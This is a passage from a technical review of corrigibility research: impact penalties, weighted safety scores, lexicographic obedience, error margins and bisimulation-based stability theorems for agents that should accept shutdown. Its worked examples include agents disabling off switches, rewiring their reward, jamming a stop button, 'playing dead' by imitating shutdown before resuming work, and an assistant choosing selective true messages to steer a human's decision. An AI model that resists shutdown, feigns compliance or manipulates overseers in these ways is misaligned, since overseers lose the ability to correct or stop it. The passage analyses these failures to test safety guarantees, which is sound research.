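Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five small grids, with 30 randomly generated auxiliary rewards. In one grid, an off switch ends the episode unless the agent disables it within two steps, and the agent can't reach its goal without disabling it. The best outcome is therefore for the agent to leave the switch alone and fail the task. The other grids test whether the agent avoids pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, blocking a pallet moving towards a person, or rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back.

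| Agent | Leaves the off switch alone | Other failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | No | Crate, person |
| AUP, planning nine steps ahead | Yes | None |
| AUP, comparing a single step | No | None |
| AUP, penalising only losses | No | None |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | No | Pallet |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Yes | Vase |
| Relative reachability | No | Vase |

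Relative reachability is an earlier penalty on making states harder to reach. Like the AUP variant that penalises only losses, it doesn't discourage the agent from disabling its off switch, because staying on makes no state harder to reach.

The single-step version fails because the agent can wait a step before disabling the switch. $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ assumes that, after one step of doing nothing, the agent will pursue the auxiliary goal as well as it can, which includes disabling the switch at the next step. Doing nothing now is therefore valued almost as highly as disabling the switch now. Turner and colleagues put the penalty at only 1 in such a case, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would make it $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at the discount factor they used. To remedy this, they simulate several steps of doing nothing after each choice and compare the states at the end, which requires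 a model of the environment.

The single-step agents left the switch alone once $\lambda$ exceeded 1, but they also stopped finishing ordinary tasks. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the reward for success becomes $1 - \lambda$. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high $\lambda$ and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

The auxiliary rewards were random, and as few as five were enough on the crate grid. Random rewards can work because very different goals often depend on the same things, such as intact equipment and an agent that is still running. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended the method to SafeLife, a set of larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. With a single random auxiliary reward,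 the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects, with modest overhead. These experiments measured damage to the surroundings and did not test whether the agent would obey an off switch.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that penalising change in both directions hinders desirable changes more than penalising only losses would. Suppose the parcel robot's button has broken and the robot could repair it. The repair would make a shutdown more likely and so change the auxiliary value, and AUP would penalise it just as it would the sabotage.

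*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still builds on AUP, but Turner, who invented the method, does not claim that it solves the shutdown problem. His dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and states that none of the dissertation's approaches reliably prevents power-seeking.

### Five terms in order of weight

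AUP trades impact against the task at the rate $\lambda$, so a large enough task reward buys any amount of impact. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, limits the task reward and gives the safety terms enough weight to beat it every time. The setting is the partially observable off-switch game of Garber and colleagues, with messages from the assistant added. The assistant's score is a weighted sum of five terms:

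| Term | Value | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference, $U_1$ | $+1$ for waiting, $-1$ for acting or switching itself off | 10 |
| Switch access, $U_2$ | Minus the change in the probability that the off switch works | 7 |
| Truthfulness, $U_3$ | $+1$ if all its messages are true, $-1$ otherwise | 6 |
| Low impact, $U_4$ | Minus the average change in a set of auxiliary values, from $-1$ to 0 | 5 |
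| Task, $U_5$ | Between $-B$ and $B$ | 1 |

The low-impact term is a form of AUP calculated from the assistant's beliefs, since it can't see the state directly. Writing $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ for the weights, from largest to smallest, Nayebi requires

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{W1:}\quad & \alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5\\
\text{W2:}\quad & \alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5\\
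\text{W3:}\quad & \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5
\end{aligned}$$

Here $c_{\min}$ is the low-impact term's nonzero value closest to zero. With $B = 1$ and $c_{\min} = -0.5$, the example weights satisfy all three inequalities: 10 exceeds 9.5, 6 exceeds 3.5, and 5 exceeds 4.

The proof that waiting beats acting compares the worst case of one with the best case of the other.

1. Suppose the assistant waits and everything else goes as badly as possible. It gets 10 for waiting, loses 6 for lying and 5 for impact, and loses 1 on the task. Waiting never disables the switch, so $U_2$ is 0. The total is $-2$.
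2. Suppose it acts without approval and everything else goes as well as possible. It loses 10, gains 6 for telling the truth and gains 1 on the task. The total is $-3$.
3. Waiting is better by at least 1, so an assistant that ever acts without approval could raise its score by waiting instead.

In symbols, the gap is $\Delta_1 = 2\alpha_1 - 2\alpha_3 - \alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5$, and condition W1 makes it positive. Similar comparisons show that replacing a lie with a true message gains at least $\Delta_2 = 2\alpha_3 - \alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5 = 5$, and that avoiding an unnecessary impact gains at least $\Delta_3 = |c_{\min}|\alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5 = 0.5$. The weight on switch access appears in none of these expressions because an assistant that always waits never touches the switch.

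Unlike the robot in the original off-switch game, Nayebi's assistant waits for the human regardless of what it believes or how badly she decides, because its score directly rewards waiting. This makes the result robust but less surprising. It guarantees obedience, not good outcomes. For example, if a plan is worth $-2$, shutdown is worth $-1$ and the human approves everything, a perfectly deferential assistant carries out the plan even though shutdown would be better. Nayebi proves that the human's expected utility is at least 0 if she is vigilant and shutdown is harmless, the conditions Carey and Everitt laid down.

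The drawback comes from W3, which makes even the mildest impact outweigh the whole range of the task, so the task only decides between plans with equal impact. Suppose carrying out a plan would change the auxiliary values by 0.5 on average, and a refusal would change nothing. Approval then brings a penalty of 2.5, while the best possible task result beats the worst by only 2. The assistant does best by sending whichever true message is most likely to make the human refuse. Nayebi relies on the low-impact term to block true but misleading statements when they lead towards something irreversible. Here the same term gives the assistant a reason to be selective about which true statements it makes.

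How often this happens depends on the auxiliary goals. Moving a parcel makes a small change to what anyone could do with it, so a broad set of goals could stop the robot from sorting at all. When $c_{\min}$ is very close to 0, W3 also requires a very large $\alpha_4$. In the workshop version presented in January 2026, Nayebi suggests rounding every impact up to a multiple of some fixed amount. The weights can then stay moderate, but the assistant treats a trivial impact as a substantial one.

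The workshop version also adds an auxiliary value that is 1 as long as nobody has changed the assistant's terms and weights. It is meant to stop the assistant from rewriting them or getting people to rewrite them. But an assistant that reported a fault in its own weights would cause such a change, so the penalty would discourage the report. The switch access term has a similar drawback, since it penalizes the assistant as much for a repair as for a breakage.

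### What the no-go result rules out

Nayebi motivates the five terms with an impossibility result about single rewards. It concerns partially observed environments with three features:

- an *off* action, after which the reward is 0 forever;
- a *rewire* action, which replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest genuine reward;
- catastrophic states in which every action earns a positive reward.

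Nayebi concludes that no single reward function whose discounted sum the agent maximises can meet all five of the 2015 demands across this class of environments. The proof goes through the features in turn. The agent avoids *off* whenever continuing is worth more than 0. It rewires its reward because no genuine reward is as high. It takes a path through a catastrophe if that is the only way to reach a very valuable resource.

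Yet the five-term score is still a single number, and in the game with many rounds the assistant maximises its discounted sum. Nayebi answers that the weight gaps avoid the impossibility by making the safety terms dominate the bounded task reward, but this is only part of the explanation. The score breaks the assumption about catastrophes, because acting without approval earns at most $-3$ in any state, but it does not remove the problem of rewiring. The largest genuine score in the example is $10 + 6 + 1 = 17$, so the constant reward from rewiring would be above 34. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a lifetime of perfect behaviour is worth at most 170. An assistant that rewired its score would lose at most 29 in the first round and then collect more than $9 \times 34 = 306$. Changing the finite weights does not help, because the constant is always more than twice the largest score they allow. Nayebi's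 assistant avoids this problem only because the designer fixes the terms and the game has no action that overwrites the total.

The result rules out a reward that favours catastrophes or that the agent can overwrite with something larger, but it does not rule out all single rewards. The three-state robot had a single reward, with values of 0, $-1$ and $-2$, and its only optimal policy was to comply. In a talk on the paper, Nayebi objected that in older proposals an *unrestricted* task reward can outweigh any finite penalty. The five-term score works because of the restriction to values between $-B$ and $B$, and a designer could put the same restriction on an ordinary reward with a penalty for disobedience.

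Keeping the terms separate lets developers test each one by itself. The early version of the paper suggests measuring deference by the probability a language model assigns to a stop signal, and truthfulness by fact-checking. It calls the framework implementable, but by January 2026 Nayebi was more careful, writing that the results "do not constitute a turn-key solution for current LLMs".

### How much error the weights absorb

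If developers have to learn the terms from data, the score the assistant maximises will differ from the intended one. Nayebi bounds the damage in a single round. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ be the largest error in the learned score and $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ the amount by which the assistant's policy falls short of the best achievable score. The probability that the assistant acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most

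$$C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}), \qquad C = \frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}.$$

For the example weights, $C = 1 + 0.2 + 2 = 3.2$. To keep the probability of failure at or below 1%, the total error in brackets must be no more than $0.01/3.2$, or about 0.003. The score ranges from $-29$ to 17, so the permitted error is about 1/9,000 of its largest magnitude. If the assistant plans perfectly, the error in the learned score must be less than 0.0008.

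Wider gaps help somewhat. Weights of 10, 5.1, 5, 3 and 0.05 give margins of 6.9, 6.9 and 1.4 and raise the permitted total error to about 0.01. But the task's contribution to the score now ranges only from $-0.05$ to 0.05, so an error of 0.01 is a tenth of that range.

The abstract describes the terms as learned to a given mean-squared error. That average is not enough for the theorem, because $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error over *every* possible history. A network that is accurate on average can be badly wrong in a rare situation, and an assistant searching for a high score has a reason to steer into situations the network overrates. Hard-coding a term removes its error. This is easy for deference, because a program can check whether the assistant waited, but much harder for truthfulness or impact.

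### Many rounds

In the version with many rounds, the assistant maximises the discounted sum of its scores, and what it does now can change every later score. Nayebi allows for the worst case, in which each later score changes by twice the bound $B_{\max} = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$. All three margins must therefore exceed

$$\tau = \frac{2B_{\max}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

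With the example weights, $B_{\max}$ is 29 and the smallest margin is 0.5. The condition then holds only for $\gamma$ below about 0.0085, so the next round must count for less than 1% of the present one.

Other weights do only slightly better. In the appendix, Nayebi considers the conditions one at a time and concludes that, when $c_{\min} = -1$, suitable weights exist for any $\gamma$ below 1/3. The conditions are stricter when they must all hold at once, because raising one weight shrinks the margins above it and raises $B_{\max}$.

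1. The third margin exceeds $\tau$ only if $\alpha_4 > \tau$.
2. The second margin then requires $2\alpha_3 > \tau + \alpha_4 > 2\tau$, so $\alpha_3 > \tau$. Since $\alpha_2$ is larger than $\alpha_3$, it exceeds $\tau$ too.
3. The first margin requires $2\alpha_1 > \tau + 2\alpha_3 + \alpha_4 > 4\tau$, so $\alpha_1 > 2\tau$.
4. Adding the weights gives $B_{\max} > 5\tau = 10B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Hence $\gamma/(1-\gamma) < 1/10$, and $\gamma < 1/11$.

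The case $\gamma = 0.2$ confirms that the bound of 1/3 is too high. In that case $\tau$ is half of $B_{\max}$, so $\alpha_4$ would have to exceed half of a total that includes three larger weights, which is impossible. With $c_{\min} = -0.5$, the same steps give $\gamma < 1/20$.

For larger discount factors, the appendix proposes reward clipping, which restricts scores to between $-M$ and $M$ for some limit $M$. Clipping lowers the bound on later scores, but it also limits the margin between any two scores to $2M$. The margin must exceed $2M\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is impossible once $\gamma$ reaches 1/2.

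A small $\gamma$ loosens the theorem's bound on the probability of failure over $n$ rounds, because the bound contains the factor $1 + \gamma^{-1} + \dots + \gamma^{-(n-1)}$. Late rounds hardly count in the discounted total, so an assistant whose total is nearly optimal may still do almost anything in them. At $\gamma = 1/11$ and ten rounds, the factor is about 2.6 billion, and the permitted error shrinks accordingly.

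The theorem also covers a "control meter", which runs from 0 to 1 as people lose control of the assistant. If no failure occurs, the probability that the meter ever exceeds $\ell$ within $n$ rounds is at most $e^{-\ell^2/(2n)}$. Even for $\ell$ close to 1, this bound is about 61% for one round and 95% for ten.

The last part of the theorem compares the human's expected benefit with what she would get by shutting the assistant down at once. The lower bound on the difference starts from $(g - B)$ times the discounted number of rounds, where $g$ is the lowest expected task value in any round without a failure. No task value exceeds $B$, so Nayebi's condition for the bound to be informative, $g \ge B$, holds only when $g = B$, and the permitted error is then exactly 0. The problem is the assumption that shutdown might be worth as much as $B$ in every round. A designer who knows that shutdown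 is never worth more than 0 can replace $g - B$ with $g$, and the bound then permits some error whenever $g$ is positive. The workshop version leaves the theorem unchanged.

The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so these limits show that it doesn't cover ordinary discount factors, not that the design fails there. What happens depends on details that the theorem's worst case ignores, such as the score after shutdown. By Nayebi's definition, the deference term is 0 once the assistant is off. Suppose the human will switch the assistant off if it asks for approval now, but would approve everything from the next round onwards. An assistant that asks gets 10 for deference now and nothing more from that term afterwards. One that acts without asking gets $-10$ now and 10 in every later round, which at $\gamma = 0.9$ is worth 90. In the present round, acting loses it 20 on deference and at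 most 14 on the other terms. Unless those other terms favour being off later on, it acts. This is the blocking inequality again, except that the reward lost through shutdown is the reward for obedience. The designer could keep giving the deference reward after shutdown, which would be another form of compensation for being off.

This design needs no incentive to meet the requirement about successors, because any new agent inherits the same five terms by definition. If somebody later alters those terms, the theorem no longer applies, and Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an altered agent will ever misbehave.

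### Weights that never run out

Nayebi's weights work in a single round because the task reward there has a known limit. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that no finite weight is enough when the number of tasks is unlimited.

They describe each option by whether the robot shuts down and what it does about its task. If preferences about one don't depend on the other, the robot's utility is a sum of two parts. They prove that the shutdown part must then depend on the current instruction if the robot is to avoid both resisting shutdown and causing it. In the simplest version, the robot gets a bonus $K$ for following the instruction, whether that was to stop or to carry on, and $K$ is larger than any difference the task can make to its utility.

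Developers might have trouble teaching a robot such a bonus from people's choices. If the data leave out the instruction, the robot learns to favor, in every situation, whichever of stopping and carrying on people chose more often. Benavoli and colleagues prefer to build the bonus in and have the robot learn only the task part.

A fixed bonus still fails if tasks accumulate. Suppose each job is worth 1 and the bonus $K$ is 5. A robot told to stop with three jobs left would get 5 for stopping or 3 for finishing them, so it stops. With ten jobs left, it would get more for finishing them, so it keeps working. $K$ therefore has to grow with the number of jobs. An infinite $K$ would be large enough for any number of jobs, but it would make every obedient option worth infinity, so the robot would have no reason to prefer one that sorts more parcels.

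Their solution is lexicographic priority, which gives each option one score for obedience and another for the task. The robot compares obedience first and uses the task score only to break ties. No number of jobs can then make up for disobeying, and the robot can still rank its obedient options. Benavoli and colleagues call such preferences non-Archimedean, meaning that no quantity of the lesser good adds up to the greater one.

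The argument against finite weights assumes that the robot doesn't discount future jobs. If it can earn at most 1 per step and has a discount factor of $\gamma$, everything it could ever earn is worth at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. A bonus above 10 is then enough to outweigh the task at $\gamma = 0.9$, and one above 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$, provided that the limit on the reward per step is right. Lexicographic priority doesn't need that limit, and the robot still obeys however large the error in the task reward is.

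The loss in usefulness appears once outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues point out that driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive out for coffee. They think shutdown is an easier case, because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, just as they have a qualified pilot ready when an autopilot switches off.

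Even a clear instruction may not reach the robot. Suppose the parcel robot receives stop signals with probability 99.9999% near the operator and 99.9998% at the far end of the warehouse. If it ranks the probability of obeying above everything else, it never goes to the far end, however many parcels are waiting there. The task would affect its choice only when options tie exactly on that probability, which rarely happens when probabilities can take any value.

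Treating small differences as ties brings a different problem. Say the robot ignores differences in reliability of less than one percentage point and can choose among three plans:

| Plan | Probability of obeying | Parcels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99.9% | 10 |
| B | 99.2% | 20 |
| C | 98.5% | 30 |

The agent prefers B to A and C to B, because the plans in each pair tie on obedience and the preferred plan sorts more parcels. But it also prefers A to C, because those two differ by 1.4 points on obedience, so its preferences are circular. Rounding each probability to fixed levels avoids the circularity but creates sharp boundaries, where a tiny difference in reliability again outweighs any number of parcels.

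The robot may also be unsure what the instruction was. In the utility that Benavoli and colleagues propose, stopping when told to carry on and carrying on when told to stop are equally bad. A robot that maximises its expected obedience score therefore stops only if it thinks a stop order is more likely than not. At 49% it carries on, and the designer can't correct this through the task score, because the robot uses that score only to break ties. The designer has to change the obedience score instead, so that missing a stop order counts for more than stopping needlessly. If a missed order counted 99 times as much, the robot would stop whenever it put the chance of an order above 1%, and it would lose working time each time it stopped without an order.

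## How large the margin must be when the reward or the environment is slightly wrong

All the conditions so far compare values that a designer computes from a reward function and a model of the environment. Both will contain small errors that add up over a long future.

### Errors in the reward

Suppose the designer's figure for each reward is wrong by at most $e$. A policy's value is then wrong by at most

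$$e + \gamma e + \gamma^2 e + \dots = \frac{e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The same limit applies to the value of the best policy, because no policy's value moves further than that. The margin is the difference between two such values. In the worst case, the designer overestimates the value of complying by $e/(1-\gamma)$ and underestimates the value of avoiding shutdown by the same amount. The computed margin must therefore exceed

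$$\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $e = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ this is 2, or 200 times the error in a single reward. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it is 0.2.

A designer who knows where the errors are can use a smaller margin. The parcel robot's value when off is exactly 0, and it earns the current step's reward whether it complies or jams the button. An error of $e$ in the reward per step therefore changes its margin by only $\gamma p e/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.495 at even odds and $\gamma = 0.99$.

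### Errors in the environment and in planning

The designer may also have the transition probabilities wrong. Let $\eta$ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next state after any action. For rewards between 0 and 1, a standard result called the simulation lemma limits the error in a policy's value to

$$\frac{e}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\eta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The second term has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ because the agent can make a wrong move at any step, and each one can affect every later reward. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the term is 99, and no policy can be worth more than 100.

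The lemma overstates the problem, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out, because it can count more probability as misplaced than there is. They prove that the largest possible error is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-e}{1-\gamma(1-\eta)}.$$

With $e = 0$ and the same $\eta$ and $\gamma$, the limit is 49.75. A two-state case reaches it. In the model, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but in the true environment it has a 1% chance at each step of entering a state with reward 0 that it can never leave. So the worst error of this size is to overlook a small, constant chance of shutdown. In Saklakov's model, 49.75 is also the most reward an agent should give up to remove such a chance.

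The comparison of complying with avoiding doubles the figure again:

| Error at every step | Margin needed, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Margin needed, $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards wrong by 0.01 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.1% of probability misplaced | 0.18 | 18 |
| 1% of probability misplaced | 1.65 | 99.5 |
| *Largest possible value* | *10* | *100* |

For a patient agent, a 1% error in the transitions can eliminate nearly any margin. An error that occurs only once has a much smaller effect. If the parcel robot's designer misjudges only the chance of the next press, by one percentage point, the margin changes by $0.99 \times 0.01 \times 100 = 0.99$.

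Larger rewards don't help. In the version of the lemma in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), the transition term grows in proportion to the largest reward, so a big bonus for obedience also increases the error that a wrong transition probability can cause.

The margin must also allow for imperfect planning. Suppose the agent's policy falls short of the best possible value by at most $\varepsilon$, and avoiding shutdown is worth less than complying by a margin of at least $m$. If the agent avoids shutdown with probability $x$, it loses at least $xm$, so $x$ is at most $\varepsilon/m$. With a margin of 2 and a shortfall of 0.5, the agent could still avoid shutdown a quarter of the time. To keep the probability below 1%, the margin has to be more than 100 times the shortfall. Nayebi's bound on the probability of failure has the same form, with errors divided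 by margins.

### A distance between environments

The simulation lemma compares environments that have the same states. But a robot that moves to a new warehouse may find extra rooms or a second off switch. Gunter and colleagues ask when an agent that shuts down in one environment will also do so in a similar one, even if the states differ. They measure similarity by a bisimulation distance. For a state $s$ in one MDP, with rewards $R$ and transition probabilities $P$, and a state $t$ in another, with $R'$ and $P'$, it is the number that satisfies

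$$d(s,t) = \max_a \big[ (1-w)\,|R(s,a) - R'(t,a)| + w\, W_d\big(P(s,a),\, P'(t,a)\big) \big].$$

The first term compares the immediate rewards, and the second compares where the action leads. The Wasserstein distance, $W_d$, is the smallest amount of movement needed to turn one probability distribution into the other, where moving probability $x$ across a distance $d$ counts as $xd$. Two states are therefore close if each action gives about the same reward in both and leads to states that are themselves close. The weight $w$, which is at least $\gamma$ and below 1, sets how heavily later differences count.

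If $w = 0.9$, the distance between a state that gives a reward of 1 forever and one that gives 0 forever satisfies $d = 0.1 \times 1 + 0.9d$, so $d = 1$. If the rewards are 1 and 0.9, the distance is 0.1. States at distance 0 are called bisimilar, and an agent can treat them as one state without losing any reward. If none of the 97 dreams in the Dreamland example gives any reward, they count as a single state.

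Gunter and colleagues compare whole environments by matching each state in either one with the nearest state in the other. The distance between the environments is the largest gap between a state and its match. This distance depends on the units of reward, so doubling every reward in an environment gives a nonzero distance from the original, even though it changes no agent's choices. They suggest rescaling the rewards to make the environments match as closely as possible.

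Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, connect a version of this distance to the agent's losses. Their version gives reward differences full weight, and the best achievable values from two states never differ by more than the distance between them. If a policy falls short by at most $\varepsilon$ in the old environment and carries over unchanged to a new one, its shortfall there is at most

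$$\frac{2d}{1-\gamma} + \frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $d$ is the largest distance between a new state and the old state it is matched with. With $d$ and $\varepsilon$ both 0.01 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the shortfall can reach 3.99. Unless the margin in the new environment is larger than that, the bound permits the agent to avoid shutdown every time.

Calculating the distance takes a lot of computation. For two environments of equal size, doubling the number of states multiplies the worst-case work by more than 32, or by only 4 if every action has just one possible outcome. *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (2024) offers a faster method for Markov chains. These describe an agent whose policy is already fixed, so the method doesn't help with a guarantee about every good policy.

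Estimating the distance from data is harder still. Tao and colleagues give a formula for the number of samples that is enough to guarantee a chosen accuracy. For 20 states, rewards that differ by at most 1, $\gamma = 0.9$, and an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 600 million samples for each state-action pair. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it gives about 7 trillion. Fewer samples may be enough in practice, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

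### The stability theorem

Gunter and colleagues call an MDP $(N, \varepsilon)$-safe if every policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal reaches a shutdown state in at most $N$ expected steps from any starting state. The margin is $\varepsilon$, because a policy that takes more than $N$ expected steps must have a value at least $\varepsilon$ below optimal in some state.

In the three-state robot example, the rewards were 0 when off, $-1$ when asked to stop and $-2$ with the button jammed. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot loses 0.9 in discounted return each time it ignores the operator, 2.61 if it jams the button and 1.71 each time it keeps running with the button jammed. A policy within 0.1 of optimal therefore disobeys a request with probability at most 1/9 and, when the button is jammed, keeps running with probability at most 6%. From either of the last two states, the robot reaches *off* in fewer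 than 2.3 steps on average, so the environment is $(3, 0.1)$-safe.

By the theorem, every $(N, \varepsilon)$-safe MDP has some $\delta$ between 0 and 1 such that any MDP less than $\delta$ away from it is $(N+1, \varepsilon/2)$-safe, provided that the nearby MDP's shutdown states are isolated. A shutdown state is isolated if it lies more than $\sqrt{\delta}$ away from every non-shutdown state. The designer can bring both safety figures as close to $N$ and $\varepsilon$ as they like by choosing a smaller $\delta$.

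1. Merge all bisimilar states in the old environment. If $\delta$ is less than half the smallest distance that remains, each new state matches exactly one merged state.
2. A policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of optimal in the new environment then corresponds to one within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in the old. That policy reaches shutdown in at most $N$ expected steps.
3. Moving probability $x$ between states more than $\sqrt{\delta}$ apart costs more than $x\sqrt{\delta}$. The total cost can be only about $\delta$, so no transition probability differs by more than about $\sqrt{\delta}$.
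4. If $\delta$ is small enough, such differences add less than one step to the expected time.

The theorem gives no explicit bound on $\delta$, but a simple case shows its approximate size. Suppose the agent has a 1/100 chance of shutting down at each step, so the expected number of steps is $N = 100$. Adding one expected step lowers that chance to 1/101, a drop of about 0.0001. For the argument in the proof to work, $\sqrt{\delta}$ has to be about that small, so $\delta$ has to be about $10^{-8}$. With $w = \gamma$, an error of $10^{-8}$ in every reward would be enough to reach that limit.

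The theorem also covers fewer agents than its name suggests. It requires every near-optimal policy to lead to shutdown eventually, as happens with the agents of Martin and colleagues when all their rewards are negative. A robot that would work forever unless somebody stopped it qualifies only if the model starts from the moment of the shutdown request. The designer must also know which reward the agent is pursuing, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that has learned a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. It does apply to a badly chosen reward, as long as the reward is known and favours shutting down.

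### Playing dead

Without isolated shutdown states, the guarantee fails. Gunter and colleagues show this by adding one state to a safe environment and redirecting to it every transition that used to lead to *off*. The new state is almost identical to *off*, except that one action there pays a tiny reward $q$ and, with probability $q$, returns the agent to a state where it can earn more.

Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $q = 0.001$, and suppose that going back to work is worth 5. The robot appears to shut down and lies still for 1,000 steps on average. Then it gets up and works, plays dead again, and so on without end. The distance between playing dead and being off is at most

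$$\frac{q}{1-\gamma+\gamma q} \approx 0.0099.$$

The two environments are about equally close. Reducing $q$ can bring them arbitrarily close to each other and makes the robot lie still for longer, but the robot never shuts down. The expected time to shutdown is at most $N$ when $q$ is 0 and infinite for every other $q$.

In this construction the robot cannot reach the real *off* state. Making that state reachable again wouldn't restore the guarantee, because playing dead is worth about 0.05 and being off is worth 0. An optimal robot that could choose between them would always play dead.

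The isolation condition excludes this case. For environments 0.0099 apart, $\delta$ must be larger than 0.0099, so a shutdown state must lie at least 0.099 from every other state, and the fake shutdown state is ten times closer than that. But the condition applies to the new environment, which the designer knows less well than the old one. A computer in hibernation or a program with a scheduled restart could be a fake shutdown state of this kind.

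The example works because the distance discounts the future, while the probability that the agent ever shuts down is not discounted. A one-in-a-thousand chance of waking hardly affects discounted reward, but over unlimited time the robot is certain to wake. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, study a distance without discounting and find the same jump. They compare a coin that shows heads forever with one that is tossed until it lands on tails. The distance is 0 if the second coin can never land on tails, but 1, the maximum, if it has any chance of doing so, however small.

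Fatmi and colleagues propose a stricter test for treating two states as equivalent. It requires a way to pair up their random moves so that both processes end up in the same state with probability 1. They prove that if two states pass, the distance between them stays small when the transition probabilities change slightly. *Off* and a state that perfectly imitates it would fail, since neither ever leads to the other or to a common state.

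Their algorithm took about 49 minutes on a model with 111,294 states, but it ran out of memory on ten of the models tested. In one model, the usual test reduced 5,192 states to 16, while the stricter test reduced them only to 2,765, so most of the usual merging depended on exact probabilities. The method needs a fixed policy and doesn't account for rewards, but a designer could use it to check whether a simplified model has merged real shutdown with an imitation. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (2026) studies pairs of states that already behave differently. In one of its examples, small changes can make the distance jump for one pair but not for another.

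### Shutting down too late

Gunter and colleagues also warn that an $(N, \varepsilon)$-safe agent may not be safe in any useful sense. Any MDP becomes $(N, \varepsilon)$-safe if every action is given an extra $1/N$ chance of leading to shutdown, because the expected time to shutdown is then at most $N$ under every policy. If $N$ is a million, this is a tiny change to the environment, but an agent that takes one step per second would run for up to eleven and a half days on average and could disable every off switch it found in that time.

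The definition counts only the expected time to shutdown, so a robot that jams its button, finishes a long job and then switches itself off can satisfy it. A smaller $N$ shortens the allowed delay but doesn't forbid resistance. Gunter and colleagues suggest looking for similar theorems about Carey and Everitt's shutdown instructability, which requires the agent to obey each request.

### A fixed policy that responds smoothly

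Gunter and colleagues prove a second theorem that takes a trained policy as given and needs no reward function, so it can cover language models. Each state combines an embedding (the list of numbers that represents the input at some layer of the model) with facts about the world that the model can't see. The actions are the tokens, or pieces of text, that the model can produce. Safety is now the probability that the agent ever reaches a shutdown state, so the theorem allows a small chance of failure.

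If a deployed model receives slightly different inputs from those in testing, the embeddings move. The environment may also respond differently to the same output. Gunter and colleagues combine both changes into one number,

$$\|\delta M\| = \tfrac12\,|S|\,b\,\|\delta S\| + \|\delta T\|.$$

$|S|$ is the number of states, $\|\delta S\|$ the total distance the embeddings move, and $\|\delta T\|$ the total change in the environment's transition probabilities. The constant $b$ limits how fast the model's output probabilities can change as an embedding moves. For small enough changes, the probability of shutdown falls by less than $B\,\|\delta M\|$, where

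$$B = \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\left(1 + \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\right)|S_{\text{safe}}|.$$

$|S_{\text{safe}}|$ is the number of shutdown states, and $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which the agent can still reach shutdown. $\lambda$ is close to 1 when the agent can stay in those states for a long time.

This theorem still holds when an agent can play dead, because redirecting a transition from the real *off* state to a fake one counts as a complete change in that transition under $\|\delta T\|$, however alike the two states are. A tiny change can make the probability of shutdown jump up, but not down. For example, the probability can jump up when a state that the agent could never leave gains a small chance of leading to shutdown.

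The theorem is easier to apply than the one about near-optimal policies, because developers can estimate the probability of shutdown by running the model many times in testing. But the change it permits is tiny. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of shutting down at each step, so that $\lambda = 0.9$ and, with one shutdown state, $B = 110$. To keep the probability of shutdown from falling by more than one percentage point, $\|\delta M\|$ must stay below about 0.00009. With 1,000 states and $b = 1$, each embedding may then move by about $2 \times 10^{-10}$.

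Part of this is because the bound is loose. A changed transition matters only when the agent visits the state it starts from, and the agent visits any such state at most $1/(1-\lambda)$ times on average. For very small changes, counting visits this way reduces the factor from 110 to $1/(2(1-\lambda)) = 5$. Each embedding could then move 22 times as far, but that is still only about $4 \times 10^{-9}$.

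The constant $b$ is a bigger obstacle. Gunter and colleagues write that it can be computed efficiently from the network, but *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes that finding the exact limit on how fast a network's output can change is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. The standard attention mechanism in language models has no finite limit that holds over all inputs. The theorem needs a limit only near the inputs in question, where one exists, but developers still have to find a usable value.

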